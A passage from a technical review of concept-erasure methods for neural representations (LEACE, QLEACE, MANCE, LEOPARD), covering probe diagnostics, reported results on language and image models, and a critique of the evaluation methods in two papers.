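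Erasing with random labels helps locate the source of a leak, because traces of the maps follow the assigned label, while patterns left over from the original data follow the true class. On the four-value data, the probe would agree with the assigned label every time and with the true class half the time, so its predictions would depend only on traces of the maps. Results on real data will be less clear, because points that go through the wrong map no longer have the matched mean and covariance, and the probe wasn't trained on such data. Quirke and Belrose don't report this test, but it could help show whether ConvNeXt used traces of the maps or natural patterns in the images.

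**Control tasks** check whether the edit damages attributes it should preserve, by comparing the accuracy of probes trained for those attributes before and after the edit. The probe must be able to learn the task from the unedited data, because otherwise it has no accuracy to lose.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic probe above chance on new points, but not on the fitting points | Sampling error in the means and covariances | Fit with more data or more shrinkage; run the shuffled-label version |
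| Quadratic probe above chance on the fitting points too | A bug, wrong labels, or a method that matches covariances only partly | Compare the edited class covariances directly |
| Any probe reliably below chance | The eraser saw the probe's training and test points together | Split the data before fitting |
| MLP above the unerased baseline, label-dependent eraser | Traces of the class maps | Score with random labels |
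| MLP above the unerased baseline, label-free eraser | The edit removed distracting variation, or the baseline probe trained badly | Tune and retrain the baseline probe |
| Control tasks damaged | Too many dimensions removed, or overlap between the concepts | Compare with a random projection of equal rank |

### What matching second moments adds to LEACE

Two recent papers apply nonlinear probes to label-free erasers that go beyond matching means. Neither lists QLEACE's class maps among the methods it compares.

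Avitan and colleagues tested their MANCE family of erasers in 119 settings. Of these, 39 pair each of 13 language models with each of three concepts, using vectors from the model's middle layer. The other 80 use the image model CLIP's vectors for photographs of celebrities. They pair each of 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing a hat, with two sets of control attributes, the five most correlated with it and the five least correlated.

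Each text setting has 7,200 training points and 2,400 test points, and each image setting has 1,200 and 300. The leakage probe is a two-layer network with 128 hidden units, trained for at most 200 steps. For text, the control task is to predict profession when the erased concept is gender, the preferred answer when it is sycophancy, and helpfulness when it is safety.

In their preprocessing ablation, they train a new probe after LEACE and another after LEACE plus CovMatch, their two-direction covariance projection. The table shows probe accuracy averaged over the 13 models, with the percentage-point change in control accuracy in brackets. MANCE++ adds the loop of probe-guided edits, and its column shows the best round among those that lowered control accuracy by at most five points.

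| Concept | Always guessing the commoner class | LEACE | LEACE and CovMatch | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% (0.0) | 56.3% (−0.9) | 56.0% (−0.4) |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% (+0.2) | 68.7% (−1.6) | 53.9% (−1.4) |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% (+0.8) | 62.5% (+0.8) | 51.2% (0.0) |

On average, the covariance step therefore removed nearly all of the leakage that LEACE left for sycophancy, about half for safety and about a quarter for gender. The effect varied widely between models. For safety, the step took Qwen2.5-1.5B from 75.9% to the baseline of 51.0%, but Llama-3.2-3B only from 83.7% to 82.1%.

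The extra projection helped less on images. Average leakage fell from 6.4 percentage points above the baseline to 5.1. For the attribute "male", accuracy was 37.3 points above the baseline after LEACE and 37.7 after the extra projection.

These figures don't isolate the effect of covariance, because the projection also removes any differences in higher moments along the two directions. Full covariance matching could do better or worse.

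CovMatch can also make it harder to preserve control accuracy. Avitan and colleagues ran the MANCE loop after LEACE alone and after LEACE with CovMatch. When they allowed control accuracy to fall by up to three points, adding CovMatch cut the average distance from the baseline from 1.0 points to 0.1. When they allowed only one point, adding it increased the distance slightly, from 1.5 points to 1.7, and reduced the number of settings within the limit from 38 of 39 to 33. With images and highly correlated controls, LEACE met the one-point limit for 20 of the 40 attributes on its own and for 12 with CovMatch.

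### How far to trust those scores

One row of the ablation shows a clear probe failure. For gender in Gemma-3-12B, the probe scored 53.9% after LEACE, exactly the baseline, which suggests complete erasure, but it scored 60.6% after the further projection. A projection that ignores the label can't add information about it, so the first probe must have missed gender information that LEACE left behind.

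The control score in the same row looks unreliable too. It fell by 8.7 points after the projection but by only 1.0 after the full method, which starts from the projected vectors. The projected vectors probably still contained the control information, and the control probe failed to recover it.

Scores exactly at the baseline are common in this experiment. After LEACE and CovMatch, the sycophancy probe matches the baseline to three decimal places in 12 of the 13 models. A probe that gives the same answer for every point would produce this score, whether the concept is gone or 200 steps were too few. MANCE++ changed control accuracy for safety by 0.0 points in ten of the 13 models. If the helpfulness probe was already giving the same answer for every point before the edit, it couldn't have detected any damage. Publishing the control accuracies on unedited data would show whether this was the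 case.

The data splits may also make the erasers look more effective than they are. Avitan and colleagues use the validation points only to stop the probes early, so the probes apparently train on the same points as the eraser. Probes trained on new points might recover more information about the concept.

The iterative methods have another advantage, because Avitan and colleagues score each round of editing on the test set and report the round closest to the baseline among those within the control limit. They count a result as "at chance" if it is within half a point of the baseline. If the true leakage were two points in each of 60 rounds, with independent measurement errors of about one point, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one round would meet that criterion. The rounds share a test set, so their errors aren't independent and the real bias is smaller. But LEACE and CovMatch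 each produce a single result, so they don't benefit from this selection. Picking the round on validation data would remove the problem.

### Matching whole distributions with a projection

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to match the full class distributions by learning an orthogonal projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the projected classes. With the Gaussian kernels they use, this discrepancy is zero only when the distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and applying the projection doesn't require the label. The stronger version, which they call LEOPARD, runs LEACE first.

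They tested the eraser on BERT vectors for about 400,000 online biographies, training MLP probes for gender and for occupation. Each accuracy is an average over five runs.

| Edit | Dimensions kept | Gender probe | Occupation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 767 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 400 | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
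| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Baseline without the vectors | – | 53.5% | 33.5% |

The gender probe comes close to the baseline only after the projection has discarded most of the representation. This fits the earlier limit on affine erasers. If the class covariances differ in every direction, an affine eraser that matches them exactly can keep at most 384 dimensions here, and matching the whole distribution can only be harder. The paper doesn't test a random projection of equal rank, so it is unclear how much of the loss in occupation accuracy comes from having fewer dimensions and how much from the overlap between gender and occupation.

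Results on other data vary. For 300-dimensional word vectors, keeping 125 dimensions lowered the gender probe's accuracy from 96.3% after LEACE to 51.8%, where chance is 50%. (The main results table labels this row as 150 dimensions, but the supplement shows that the figures belong to 125.) The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings of word similarity fell only from 0.70 to 0.64. For tweets, the concept was whether the writer used African-American or Standard American English. With only 15 of 300 dimensions left, the probe was still 57.2% accurate, and a sentiment classifier's accuracy had fallen from 75.8% to 70.2%.

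The two papers report very different results for LEACE on biographies from the same source. After erasure, Saillenfest and Lemberger's probe still identified gender 98.6% of the time, while Avitan and colleagues' probes averaged 74.3%. The vectors come from different models, which may explain part of the gap. But Saillenfest and Lemberger trained their probe on about 260,000 biographies, and Avitan and colleagues trained theirs on 7,200, so the lower figure may reflect weaker probes more than better erasure.

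Saillenfest and Lemberger also report minimum description length, treating a higher value as better erasure. For the 100,000 biographies they used, encoding gender by blind guessing would take about 100 kilobits. Their projection to 50 dimensions scores 193.5 kilobits, and a competing neural eraser called FaRM scores 236.9. Scores above 100 kilobits mean that the probes made confident mistakes, as overfitted probes do, so a higher score beyond that point is no evidence of better erasure. FaRM has the higher score here, but the MLP probe predicts gender more accurately from FaRM's output (58.8%) than from the projection's (54.1%).
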